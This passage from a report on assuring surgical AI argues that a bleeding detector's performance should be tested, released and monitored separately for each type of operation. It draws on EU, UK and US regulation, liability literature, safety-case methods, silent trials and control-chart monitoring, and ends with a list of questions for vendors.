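The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published ten principles of good machine learning practice in January 2025. They call for clinical evaluation on data that represent the intended patients and for testing under clinically relevant conditions. According to the explanatory text, developers should consider important subgroups, the clinical environment and the model's inputs. The type of operation fits naturally under clinically relevant conditions, but the principles don't name it. They are advice to regulators and developers, not law.

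The EU Medical Device Regulation is binding and has applied since May 2021. It requires the manufacturer to specify and justify how much clinical evidence a device's "intended purpose" needs. The clinical evaluation plan must state the target groups and the indications. For most software that guides treatment, an independent organisation called a notified body then checks the evidence. It could object that a claim for lung surgery has no evidence from lung surgery, but the Regulation requires no table of results by procedure. The Regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, so a hospital may have to ask the manufacturer for the results of other detectors.

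The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. Training and test data must be "sufficiently representative" in view of the intended purpose and must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use. The requirement about setting comes closest to covering procedure type, because a thoracic operating room is arguably a different functional setting from one used for gallbladder surgery. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people, but the Act does not require performance figures by type of operation.

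The Act as adopted in 2024 would apply these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date by up to a year, so manufacturers should check the current text for the date that applies.

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) works under device regulations from 2002, which have no specific rule on AI performance in subgroups. It wrote an earlier version of the ten principles with the FDA and Health Canada in 2021, and those principles remain a fair guide to what it expects. New rules are still under discussion. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* describes British and American officials talking in October 2026 about frameworks better suited to generative AI, which is a different problem from testing a detector on each type of operation.

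### What a broad indication permits

US regulators distinguish between a device's intended use, which is its general purpose, and its indications for use, which describe the conditions and patients it is for. The list of operations a device is meant for usually appears in the indications. Guzman and colleagues describe three routes to market. The most common is 510(k), in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk, and premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices.

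A broad indication lets the manufacturer promote the device for every operation its wording covers. Under guidance from 1998, the FDA decides whether a general use includes a specific one by considering factors such as any added risk and whether the device works as a tool or a treatment. A scalpel cleared for cutting soft tissue, for example, needs no separate clearance for each organ. The FDA's fiscal 2026 list showed that guidance on general and specific intended use was still in development.

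Industry and the FDA have disagreed over this distinction for surgical robots for more than a decade. At an FDA meeting in 2015, industry and physicians argued that the agency should regulate robots like any other surgical tool (The Gray Sheet, *Regulate Robotic Surgery Devices By Function, Not Indication, Stakeholders Tell FDA*, 2015). The agency moved the other way. In *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment*, Shapiro and Mullen (2021) wrote, "Gone are the days of tool type indications", and complained that the FDA was treating new robots almost like therapies responsible for long-term outcomes. They were criticizing the FDA's *Caution with Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices in Mastectomy* (2021), which warned that nobody had established the safety and effectiveness of robots in breast removal, even though the agency had cleared them for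 other cancer operations such as hysterectomy.

The argument for treating a device like a tool is weaker for a detector than for a robot. A robotic arm holds a needle in much the same way in the abdomen and the chest, but a detector can fail on familiar instruments when the operation changes, as Kitaguchi and colleagues found when they tested one.

### How narrowly authorisations name operations

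Few authorised products resemble the detector discussed in this report, so the nearest comparisons include navigation software and robots. The table draws on Guzman and colleagues, on MedTech Dive for the Ion software, and on MedTech Dive's *5 robotic surgery trends to watch in 2026* for Hugo. It uses these sources' descriptions of what each product is for, which may be shorter than the official indication.

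| Product | What it does | Operations named |
|---|---|---|
| ScoPilot | AI that controls a laparoscope | Minimally invasive procedures |
| Paradigm | AI-guided views and measurements | Spine surgery |
| Ion software | AI navigation for a robotic bronchoscope | Lung biopsy |
| MIRA | Miniature surgical robot | Removal of part or all of the colon |
| Versius | Surgical robot | Gallbladder removal |
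| Hugo | Surgical robot | Urology |

Most of these indications are narrow. Medtronic obtained clearance for Hugo in urology in December 2025 and plans to seek clearance for general surgery and gynaecology separately. The FDA authorised GI Genius in 2021 only for marking possible polyps on colonoscopy video. When an indication names one operation, the overall result is the result for that operation, although subgroups within it still matter.

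ScoPilot has the broadest description and is the closest to a general surgical AI. It also has a predetermined change control plan, which lets its developer update the software within agreed limits. A clearance for minimally invasive procedures does not show that the manufacturer measured performance in every type of procedure, so a hospital considering such a product should ask which operations supplied the test cases and how many came from each.

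The FDA's conditions for MIRA come closer to a subgroup requirement. As reproduced in Innolitics' *MIRA Surgical System*, they require data on the robot's control of instruments in "a variety of disease etiologies" (causes of disease) relevant to its intended use. The test patients must also represent the intended population. These conditions are more specific than asking for representative data, and a regulator could write a similar one for video detectors that names types of operation instead of causes of disease.

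The FDA's newest document on surgical robots, a 50-page draft from September 2026, covers subjects including clinical data, labelling and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). It excludes autonomous and remotely operated systems (Medmarc, 2026, *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*). Because the draft concerns robots that a surgeon controls, developers of separate video software can't rely on it to decide how many operations to test.

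### Use outside the indication, and who answers for a failure

US law generally lets doctors use a legally marketed device outside its indications to treat their own patients, though the manufacturer may not promote that use. If the manufacturer removed lung surgery from the detector's indications, a surgeon could therefore still use it during a lung resection without the hospital automatically breaking device law. But if the detector missed a bleed, the hospital would have no evidence from the manufacturer to cite. The EU's AI Act goes further and requires organisations that use a high-risk system to follow its instructions, once those duties apply.

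The Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) has two papers on these questions. In one, *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues divide possible liability between the developer, the hospital and the surgeon. They stress that courts have decided few such cases, so they apply existing principles of negligence and product liability.

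The developer may be liable for a defective design, inadequate testing or a failure to warn. The developer must explicitly tell users about an AI system's known limits, such as situations in which it has not been validated. A manufacturer that knew of the 40% result in lung resection and advertised only the 91.8% would be at serious risk of liability for failure to warn. One that claimed its system worked for lung resection without ever testing it there could face a complaint about inadequate testing.

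The hospital has to check a system before adopting it, make sure it suits the hospital's patients, and keep monitoring it. Hashimoto and colleagues write that a hospital could be negligent if it uses a system that lacks approval for "the specific clinical context". They add that suppliers can use disclaimers and indemnity clauses to shift risk to the hospital. A hospital's lawyers should therefore read the contract alongside the indications for use, because broad indications may come with a broad disclaimer in the contract.

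The surgeon remains responsible for the patient. Courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty software or guidelines, and a surgeon who follows a recommendation that a reasonable colleague would have known was wrong can be negligent. This reasoning applies better to a wrong instruction than to a missed bleed, because a surgeon who gets no alert has nothing to question. A dispute over a missed bleed is more likely to be about whether the surgeon should have been watching anyway and whether anyone had disclosed how often the detector misses.

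Hashimoto and colleagues give an example very close to the running one, in which a vision system identifies surgical events with 98% accuracy but fails to detect bleeding behind smoke. They classify this as a problem of inappropriate metrics. Their remedies include hospital committees that vet each system, regular audits, and certification for surgeons who use a particular tool. They also want developers to build in guardrails restricting a tool to suitable clinical situations, which supports limiting a detector to an approved list of operations.

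A new EU directive on product liability expressly treats software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient seeking compensation will have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A published detection rate for the type of operation involved would be useful evidence for either side.

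### What the surgical society proposes

The second SAGES paper, by Guzman and colleagues, is a working draft that proposes three tiers of risk. Low-risk tools include planning software that gives no live guidance. Moderate-risk tools guide surgeons in real time under human oversight, and a bleeding detector would probably belong there. High-risk tools can start an irreversible action themselves or guide surgeons around critical anatomy. Software that marks where to cut might therefore face stricter rules than a bleeding detector.

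For the moderate tier, Guzman and colleagues want clinical studies at several sites, an evaluation of bias, and quarterly performance reports. They ask for evidence from multiple institutions, diverse patients and users with different levels of expertise, but not for separate results by operation. In their table, they call for a minimum number of procedures but leave the number blank and do not specify whether it would apply to each type of operation or to all of them together. That choice would decide whether the lung result counts for this report's invented detector.

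Guzman and colleagues also argue that surgical societies should help choose the measures, because the right trade-off depends on how harmful a miss is. They compare a melanoma detector that has 90% sensitivity and specificity with one that has 96% sensitivity but only 30% specificity, and prefer the second because a missed melanoma can be fatal. By the same reasoning, societies could set a higher acceptance floor for operations in which an unnoticed bleed is more dangerous.

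### Reporting standards for published studies

Reporting standards tell researchers what to include in a paper. Journals can insist on them, but they don't decide whether a device may be sold, and a study can follow one perfectly while reporting a poor result. Three are relevant to detectors:

| Standard | Scope | What it asks about subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI (2025) | Studies of how accurately an AI test diagnoses | Analyses of how accuracy varies, and attention to bias and fairness |
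| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Studies that develop or test prediction models | Performance with confidence intervals, including for "key subgroups" |
| STANDING Together (2024) | Health data sets and their use in AI | Groups at risk of worse performance, chosen in advance, with results for each |

STARD-AI best suits a study of a bleeding detector, because such a study compares the detector's output with a reference standard. It builds on an older checklist, under which authors should distinguish planned analyses of variation in accuracy from exploratory ones. This matters when a study has many subgroups. TRIPOD+AI gives sociodemographic groups as its example of key subgroups and separately covers differences between clusters such as hospitals. STANDING Together deals mainly with people who are poorly represented in health data, and it recommends that dataset developers describe who is included and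 who is missing.

None of the three requires a table of results by type of operation. Authors can satisfy all three by naming type of operation as a key subgroup before testing, and journal editors could require this for surgical video without waiting for new standards.

### The dispute over evidence for each procedure

The main objection to making manufacturers prove a detector's performance in every operation they claim is practical. In the running example, a reliable test needed about 144 recordings of lung resection. If 20 hospitals each perform a rare operation three times a year and record every case, collecting 144 recordings takes more than two years. A manufacturer that claims 20 types of operation would need 2,880 recordings if bleeding were equally common in each. It might drop the rare ones, and patients having those operations would lose a tool that could have helped them. Guzman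 and colleagues warn more generally that excessive regulation can harm patients by delaying useful technology.

The opposing argument is that a broad claim leaves patients to bear the uncertainty about a rare operation, and they are unlikely to know that nobody has tested the detector on their kind of surgery. A current dispute over a surgical robot shows how strongly people can feel about this. In December 2025 the FDA cleared the da Vinci SP robot for nipple-sparing mastectomy. Northeastern Law's *Amy J. Reed Collaborative/HARMS Petitions FDA to Rescind Robotic Mastectomy Clearance* describes a petition by two patient safety groups to withdraw the clearance or remove that operation from the indications. In the petition, AJRC (2026) asks for complete data on cancer recurrence, disease-free survival and survival over ten years before the FDA allows the use.

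Requiring a ten-year trial for each type of operation would be out of proportion for a bleeding alarm. Long-term cancer outcomes take a decade to measure, but developers can measure an alarm's detection rate on recordings of past operations, at no risk to the patients. The burden of gathering evidence is therefore a much better argument against such trials than against a test set stratified by type of operation.

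A possible compromise is to test a few representative operations and extend the results to similar ones. The agenda of *Regulatory Session* (2026), a meeting on robotic surgery, lists "umbrella procedures" and similar procedures for discussion. This approach depends on whether surgeons can tell in advance which operations are similar for a detector. Sometimes they can, since detection of frames filmed outside the body carried over well to other operations. But the action model from Xu and colleagues did worse on hysterectomy, which was in its training data, than on lung and liver operations, which were not. A manufacturer that wants to use an umbrella procedure should have to predict the result for an operation it has left out and then measure it.

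The case for requiring separate evidence is strong for common operations. The recordings exist, the test costs little compared with a clinical trial, and a manufacturer that lacks a result for an operation can leave it out of the detector's stated uses. Rare operations are harder, but a regulator could accept a smaller test if the label gives the number of cases and the confidence interval. If there are no cases at all, the label should list the operation as untested, so that the hospital knows this when deciding whether to use the detector.

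## Deciding on release for each procedure type and checking it in use

Regulators do not set a minimum detection rate for each type of operation, so manufacturers and hospitals have to choose their own. The running example uses a minimum of 85%. The minimum should depend on the harm of a missed bleed, the harm of a false alarm, and how many bleeds the surgical team would notice without help.

### Setting the acceptance floor

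Safety engineers often start from what people or existing services already achieve. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, use the example of a stop sign detector for a self-driving car. It must find a sign in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres, with false reports in fewer than 1% of frames. They suggest deciding how many missed signs are tolerable by comparing the detector with a careful and competent human driver. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, describe a satellite system that must find 95% of active wildfires and raise no more false alerts than the current service, which averages 52 a month.

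Both examples pair a detection floor with a limit on false alarms. For a bleeding detector, both limits should count events instead of frames.

A bleeding detector helps if the team notices fewer bleeds too late with it than without it, after allowing for the harm of its false alarms. If the team always acts in time on a correct alert, the break-even detection rate is

**floor = 1 − (a − f) / b**

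where a is the share of bleeds that the team notices too late when working alone, b is the share of the detector's misses that the team notices too late when the detector is running, and f is the harm of the false alarms per bleed, measured in late-noticed bleeds.

Suppose a team without the detector notices 10% of bleeds too late. With the detector running, the team relies on it and notices 60% of the bleeds it misses too late. At the limit of one false alarm per hour, the eight lung resections in the earlier threshold example produced 24 false alarms for 10 bleeds, or 2.4 per bleed. If surgeons judge that 240 false alarms do as much harm as one late-noticed bleed, f is 2.4 / 240, or 0.01. The floor is then 1 − (0.10 − 0.01) / 0.60, or 85%.

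The result depends mostly on b. If the team watched as closely as before and noticed only 10% of the detector's misses too late, the floor would be 10%, and almost any detector would help. If b were 60%, the team would notice 36% of lung bleeds too late with a detector that finds 40% of them, compared with 10% without it. b is also the hardest number to measure, because it depends on how surgeons behave once they trust the alarm.

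Since 85% is only a break-even point, a hospital may want a margin above it, especially where noticing a bleed late is very dangerous. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) set a 90% sensitivity target for a model that predicts which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery, because they considered misses particularly harmful.

### Why the lower confidence limit has to clear the floor

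A detector that finds only 80% of bleeds in the long run should fail. Yet in a test with 20 independent bleeds, it has a 41% chance of finding at least 17, an observed rate of at least 85%. If release depended only on the observed rate, a manufacturer with a weak detector would have a better chance of passing with a small test than with a large one.

Requiring the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to reach the floor removes that incentive. With 20 bleeds, even a detector that finds every one has a lower limit of 84%, so no detector could pass. The manufacturer has to collect enough cases to show that the detector is good enough, so the hospital does not have to assume it.

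### The release table

The table below shows the running detector's results, with a floor of 85% and a limit of one false alarm per hour. The second column of lower limits allows for correlation between bleeds in the same operation, using the earlier design effect of 1.8.

| Procedure type | Bleeds found | Lower limit, bleeds independent | Lower limit, correlation counted | False alarms per hour | Decision |
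|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder removal | 760 of 800 (95%) | 93% | 93% | 0.5 | Release |
| Colorectal resection | 138 of 150 (92%) | 86.5% | 84.2% | 0.4 | Supervised trial |
| Lung resection | 20 of 50 (40%) | 28% | 24% | 0.1 | Exclusion |

The hospital should release the detector for a procedure if the lower limit reaches the floor and the false alarm rate is within its limit. A supervised trial suits a procedure whose observed rate is above the floor but whose lower limit is below it. The hospital should exclude a procedure if the observed rate is below the floor or if nobody has tested the detector on it.

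The earlier correlation of 0.2 was a guess, and the result for colorectal resection depends on it. With five bleeds per operation, colorectal resection passes if the correlation is 0.125 or less and fails if it is higher. The evaluator should therefore estimate the correlation from the recordings, using a method chosen in advance, so that no one can pick a value low enough to pass.

In a supervised trial, surgeons see the alerts while a trained observer watches the same video without seeing the alerts. The observer tells the team about any bleed they have not noticed within a few seconds, and records it. These records give the hospital a first estimate of b. The trial needs a fixed number of operations, a rule for stopping early, and any permissions the law requires.

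Recordings from the trial can also serve as a new test set. If the detector's true rate in colorectal resection is 92%, a new test with about 64 bleeding operations would pass it roughly four times in five. The evaluator should fix the number of operations beforehand, because adding a few recordings at a time to the old set until the lower limit rises above 85% would make the detector more likely to pass by chance.

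### Recording the decision in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Habli and colleagues trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. For the bleeding detector, the safety case would contain the release table, the reasons for the floor and the arrangements for monitoring.

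The top claim should name the operation. A 40% detection rate in lung resection rules out the claim that "the detector is safe enough for minimally invasive surgery", but "the detector is safe enough for gallbladder removal at this hospital" might still be true. Each further procedure type needs its own claim and evidence.

Habli and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases can become a bureaucratic exercise, as a review found after the loss of a British military aircraft in 2006, and that robust evidence of their effectiveness is lacking. A hospital should therefore spend more time on the evidence for each claim than on making the document look complete.

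### Where procedure type enters the AMLAS stages

Paterson and colleagues present AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building a safety case while developing a model. Procedure type fits into each of its six stages, though none mentions surgery.

| AMLAS stage | General task | What to add for each procedure type |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describe the system, its setting and its hazards, and allocate safety requirements to the model | The procedures covered and the harm of a missed bleed in each |
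| 2. Requirements | Turn safety requirements into measurable performance and robustness | An acceptance floor and a false alarm limit |
| 3. Data | Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Numbers of patients, bleeds and hours in the training and test sets |
| 4. Model learning | Record design choices and compare candidate models | Each candidate's results, so that a pooled score does not decide the choice |
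| 5. Verification | Test the chosen model on data that the developers have not used | The row in the release table |
| 6. Deployment | Test the installed system and plan its monitoring | A check of the procedure code, a silent trial and an alarm limit |

A performance gap is easiest to overlook in the second stage. In the stop sign example, Paterson and colleagues convert separate requirements for misses, false detections and position into a single one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. A second requirement is that the model maintain this score across ranges of rain, fog, glare and other conditions. For surgical video, procedure type belongs among these conditions. Mean average precision is a poor choice for a bleeding alarm because it does not measure performance at the threshold in use. Paterson and colleagues list how to define safety metrics precisely as one of the method's open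 questions.

Verification data can deliberately over-represent difficult cases, and AMLAS allows altered images where real ones are unavailable. A developer could add artificial smoke to lung video to find out how much smoke makes detection fail. But bleeds with artificial smoke should not count towards the lung detection rate, because nobody knows how closely they resemble real ones.

In the sixth stage, the evaluator should rerun every procedure's test set on the hardware that the hospital will use. Developers could easily skip this check, but the installed hardware may need a compressed version of the model, which can be less accurate. Accuracy may also drop more for some procedures than for others.

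*Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) describes workshops with two health AI companies. Both judged safety mostly by performance metrics and did not explicitly trace these to hazards in the wider system. Laher and colleagues warn that different types of patient may need their own metrics. Two companies are too few to represent the industry, but a manufacturer that judges safety this way can mistake a pooled score for a safety argument.

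The English NHS has published *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* to go with the method. The guidance warns that high performance is not the same as safe performance. A high overall score is unlikely to hold for a rare condition if the data contain too few cases of it. The warning is about diseases, but it applies equally well when 50 of 1,000 bleeds are lung bleeds.

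### A real deployment safety case

*A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) gives hospitals an example to follow. It covers Paige Prostate Suite, a system that marks and grades suspected cancer on images of biopsy slides. The system already had regulatory approval when three NHS trusts began using it in a study. Jia and colleagues first mapped how slides, software and staff interact, then looked for ways each step could go wrong.

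To do this, they applied a fixed set of guide words to the workflow. The same words work for a bleeding detector:

| Guide word | Prostate system | Bleeding detector |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | No warning on a slide with cancer | No alert for a new bleed |
| Commission | Warning on a benign slide | Alert without a new bleed |
| Incorrect | Slide correctly flagged, but wrong location, outline or grade | Bleed detected, but wrong location marked |
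| Late | Delayed result | Alert after the time limit |

The team identified eight hazards and rated each by probability and severity. They rated a delayed result as negligible because a pathologist can read the slide without the software. During surgery, a late bleeding alert could do as much harm as no alert, so a hospital that reuses the team's guide words can't also reuse its ratings.

In their matrix, a hazard that could cause death or permanent harm is a moderate risk if it is unlikely and a major risk if it is more common. Staff must reduce every major risk. A team that looked only at the bleeding detector's pooled miss rate of 8% might debate whether a miss is "unlikely", but misses are clearly common in lung resection, where the rate is 60%. The probability column therefore needs a separate entry for each procedure type.

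Mapping the workflow also revealed risks that depended on how a hospital had installed the system. One hospital removed patients' identities before sending slides to the software. This created a risk of matching results to the wrong patient, so the hospital's IT staff added a unique link for each patient. The equivalent risk for the bleeding detector is a wrong procedure code.

The top claim in the prostate safety case is that sufficient controls are in place for the risks of deployment at that hospital. Supporting claims cover missed cancers, false warnings, partly wrong output and delays, each with its causes and controls. As one control, the software hides its output until the pathologist clicks a button, to encourage an independent reading first. In an earlier study of the system, a pathologist changed a correct diagnosis of cancer to benign after the software highlighted a benign spot.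 Surgical software can't hide a live alarm until someone clicks, so over-reliance is harder to control in the operating room.

The published safety case is incomplete as evidence. Its ratings are qualitative, it leaves the evidence for its lowest-level claims to be added later, and Jia and colleagues did not measure how pathologists' reliance on the software changed over time. Two of them worked for the system's manufacturer. The hazard analysis is still a good template. Their proposal for a second regulatory stage at deployment would also suit surgical detectors, because their results can vary with both the hospital and the operation.

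### The wider argument

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument of Habli and colleagues places the model's safety case inside a larger one. An ethical argument sits at the top, with an argument about the whole system below it. AMLAS provides the argument about a model built for a specific purpose.

The ethical part includes a claim that benefits and remaining risks are fairly distributed, and that no group bears risk without benefit. Releasing the bleeding detector on the basis of its pooled rate of 91.8% would undermine that claim. Gallbladder patients would receive most of the benefit, while surgical teams treating lung patients would rely on an alarm that misses most of those patients' bleeds.

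The system part covers what happens both within and outside the planned conditions. For the detector, conditions outside the plan include a change to open surgery or a second procedure added midway. Habli and colleagues also treat a safety case as a document to keep updating. If monitoring later shows a lower detection rate in colorectal resection, the hospital should reopen only the claim about that procedure.

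### A silent trial at each hospital

Before surgeons see any alerts, the hospital should run the detector on live video with its output hidden from everyone treating the patient. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, call this a silent trial and argue that hospitals underuse it.

The kidney model that Kwong and colleagues tested shows why checking a model in use is worth the effort. The model had an AUROC of 0.90 on held-out images from its original data set, but 0.50 on new patients at the same hospital, which is no better than guessing. It labelled every new patient's kidney as obstructed, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero. Checking only the detection rate would not have revealed the problem.

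The main cause was a change in image format, from processed JPEG files to PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUROC to about 0.85, and a retrained version reached about 0.91 in a second silent trial. Kwong and colleagues then checked sensitivity by sex, side of the body, ultrasound machine and postal code, and found it was above 90% in every group. A hospital's video recorder could cause a similar failure by compressing images differently.

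A silent trial can take months. One at a children's hospital, described in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, ran for six months and covered 1,052 admissions. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends using the silent period to measure subgroup performance and estimate how often alerts will occur. An NHS chest X-ray project, reported in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, used its results to help prepare the hospital's safety case.

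For the bleeding detector, 30 operations of one type with five bleeds each would give an interval about as wide as the colorectal interval of 84% to 96%. An interval that wide can reveal a gross failure like the image format error, but it can't confirm that a detector performing only slightly above the floor is really above it. The hospital can also get its own value for a from the trial, because reviewers can see how quickly the team notices each bleed without help.

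### Logging and looking for misses

Once the detector is in use, each output needs to be recorded with the procedure type so that rates can be calculated for each type later. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a study of prostate biopsies, recommends recording the model version, the imaging conditions, the AI's output, the final diagnosis and any disagreement between the output and the diagnosis. A surgical log should also include the procedure code, the camera, the threshold and the times when the detector was off or withholding its output.

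Surgeons notice false alarms, but when the detector misses a bleed, there is no alert for them to question. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that an AI has classified as normal, because incident reports alone are likely to miss problems.

A laboratory at the Mayo Clinic already has a scheme of this kind. Seheult, Otteson and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach*, describe a model that helps staff find leftover leukaemia cells in blood and bone marrow. Staff report about 74 negative cases a month, and experts recheck 14 of these at random, or 84 every six months. If more than one of the 84 is wrong, the laboratory investigates. Otherwise, it can be 95% confident that at least 95% of its negative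 reports are correct.

For surgery, this scheme needs a separate sample for each procedure type. If lung resections make up 5% of operations, a random sample of 84 would contain only about four. The scheme also needs a detection rate alongside the share of correct negatives. If 5 operations in 100 contain a bleed, a detector that never raises an alert is still correct for 95% of operations. Reviewers should also watch some recordings with alerts, because a detector can find one bleed in an operation and miss the next.

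Seheult and colleagues also report that, in a patient with a blood cancer the model was not trained on, it classified about 96% of the abnormal cells as normal. A separate check for unusual input flagged about 3% of cases after launch, mainly other cancers and samples with very many leukaemia cells. A similar check could back up the procedure code by warning when the surgical detector is running on an unfamiliar operation.

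Many hospitals have no such arrangements. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after launch in 2024, but most of those did not continuously check for drift. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor or retire models in routine practice.

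### Alarm limits for each procedure

A control chart can show when a detection rate has fallen by more than chance would explain. Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, use a cumulative sum chart, which adds up small shortfalls over successive batches of cases. For falling performance, the running total after batch i is

**Sᵢ = min(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + mᵢ − μ + k)**

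where mᵢ is the detection rate in the batch, μ is the usual rate and k is an allowance for small dips. The chart signals a problem when the total falls below −h. Kundu and colleagues set h at four times the standard deviation of the rate between batches. A larger h or k gives fewer false warnings but a longer delay.

Suppose a hospital releases the detector for lung resection after retraining raises its detection rate for that operation to 95% and a new test confirms the improvement. It reviews about 20 lung bleeds a month. With the earlier correlation, the monthly rate has a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, so the limit, h, is 26. If the allowance, k, is 5 and the detection rate falls to 80%, the total drops by an average of 10 points a month and passes the limit in the third month. If lung bleeds made up 5% of the bleeds on a pooled chart, the same fall would lower the monthly rate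 by only 0.75 points, well within the allowance.

The hospital should decide in advance what it will do after a warning. For a bleeding detector, a sensible rule is to switch the detector off for the affected procedure, check for recent changes to cameras and software, and review more recordings before switching it on again.

*KAISEN* (2026) applies similar charts to differences between patient groups and reports the average time between false warnings and the delay in detecting a real change. It presents this as an initial probe, not a validated clinical tool. Any such chart depends on reviewed cases, but *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that true labels are often late, expensive or missing, and proposes separate tests for changes in the input data. In surgery, a sudden change in alerts per hour for one procedure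 could prompt an early review, although the cause might be a change in the patients.

### How long a rare operation takes to show a drop

When bleeds are rare in a procedure type, a hospital needs a long time to collect enough of them to check the detector. To notice a drop in the detection rate from 95% to 80%, it could review 27 independent bleeds and investigate if the detector missed four or more. This rule would catch the drop about 82% of the time and give a false warning in about 4% of reviews if the rate were still 95%.

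With a design effect of 1.8, 27 independent bleeds correspond to about 49 actual bleeds, from 10 operations. If one lung resection in four contains a bleed, the hospital has to review about 40 recordings to find them. Detecting a smaller fall, from 95% to 90%, requires about 170 independent bleeds, which means reviewing about 245 recordings. The table shows how long this takes if staff review every operation.

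| Operations per year | Time to detect a fall to 80% | Time to detect a fall to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.4 months | 15 months |
| 50 | 10 months | 5 years |
| 12 | 40 months | 20 years |
| 3 | 13 years | Over 80 years |

If staff review only a quarter of the recordings, each of these periods is four times as long. But full review would take one surgeon 120 hours for 40 three-hour lung resections watched at normal speed.

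A hospital that performs an operation three times a year has too few cases to monitor the detector's performance on that operation by itself. If 20 such hospitals combine their reviewed cases, they reach 40 operations in eight months. A failure at one hospital could still be hidden in the combined figure, for example if the detector handles a new camera badly, so each hospital should repeat a short silent trial after any change of equipment. If neither shared monitoring nor full review is possible, the hospital has a good reason to exclude the operation, even if the detector passed its original test.

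### Adding a new procedure type

A manufacturer that wants to add hernia repair, for example, should keep the detector off for that operation until it has completed these steps:

1. Set the floor and the false alarm limit with surgeons who perform the operation, and list its important subgroups.
2. Collect separate patients for training, for choosing the threshold and for the final test.
3. Run the locked test once, and add a row to the release table.
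4. If the model has changed, retest every procedure already on the approved list.
5. Update the safety case and obtain any regulatory clearance needed.
6. Run a silent trial at each hospital, followed by a supervised trial if the result is uncertain.
7. Add the procedure code to the approved list, with its own alarm limit and review schedule.

The fourth step can also protect hospitals when the manufacturer releases an ordinary update. *Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging* mentions a Swedish platform on which hospitals can test commercial mammography systems on their own images. A shared collection of surgical video could serve the same purpose if it had enough cases of each operation.

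### Questions for a vendor

A hospital can ask a vendor these questions before buying a detector. "Published" means the named work recommends or uses the practice. "Reasoning" means the practice follows from the evidence on gaps between procedures, but published guidance does not directly support it.

| Question | Basis |
|---|---|
| What is the intended use, and what are its limitations? | Published: *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* |
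| For each procedure type, how many patients, bleeds and hours of video did you test, and what were the detection and false alarm rates? | Reasoning |
| Why did you choose these performance measures? | Published: *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* |
| What is the acceptance floor for each procedure, and does the lower confidence limit reach it? | Reasoning |
| Do the confidence intervals allow for several bleeds in one patient? | Published: Reinke and colleagues |
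| Did you keep the final test data separate from development? | Published: Paterson and colleagues |
| Can we see the hazards, the controls and the evidence for each? | Published: Jia and colleagues |
| What happens if the procedure code is wrong, missing or changes during surgery? | Reasoning |
| Will you support a silent trial on our own equipment? | Published: McCradden and colleagues |
| Will the trial report each procedure separately? | Reasoning |
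| Does the log record the software version and imaging conditions? | Published: *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* |
| Does every entry also record the procedure type and threshold? | Reasoning |
| Who reviews cases without alerts? | Published: Seheult and colleagues |
| How many of those cases come from each procedure, and how long would a serious drop take to detect? | Reasoning |
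| Which monitoring duties are yours and which are ours, and who manages changes? | Published: *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* |
| Will you retest every approved procedure after each change to the model? | Reasoning |

If the vendor has no test results for an operation the hospital performs, the contract should require the software to stay off for that operation until someone has tested the software on it.
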